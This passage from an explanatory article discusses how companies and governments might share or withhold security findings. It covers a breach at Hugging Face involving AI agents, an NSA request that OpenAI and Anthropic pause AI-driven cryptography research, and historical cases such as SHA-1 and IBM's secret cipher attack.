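In the Hugging Face case, the companies could have connected their investigations earlier by sharing only some stolen passwords, which Hugging Face could cancel, and the names of the accounts and computers that the agents had used. Neither company would have had to explain how the agents had got in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did. Such records would help outside researchers but could also teach criminals how to repeat an attack, so companies could publish them after everyone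 affected had fixed the flaws.

A dispute in December 2026 involved information that is much harder to share safely. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the US government that their AI systems had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

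The case for secrecy is that replacing cryptography takes far longer than replacing a password. In 2005, researchers announced a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method that websites used to prove their identity. The main web browsers kept accepting it until 2017. Revealing only which method is weak could tell attackers where to look long before banks and software companies had replaced it.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. An older case supports both sides. In the 1970s, researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers. They strengthened the cipher they were designing, which became a US standard, and after talks with the NSA they kept the method secret until academic researchers published it around 1990. Meanwhile, people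 who didn't know of the method designed ciphers that it could break. A secret might not last nearly as long today, when several companies have AI systems that could make the same discovery.

Giving the findings to one agency would reduce the risk of a leak but create a conflict of interest. The NSA protects American communications and also spies on foreign ones, so it could have a reason to leave a weakness unrepaired. The US government already partly addresses this conflict for software flaws by having representatives of several agencies, including the Commerce and Treasury departments, decide together whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for intelligence work. A similar group could decide who should learn about weaknesses in cryptography. Its members could view the details in one secure place without taking copies away, which would allow a second opinion without creating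 many new targets for thieves.
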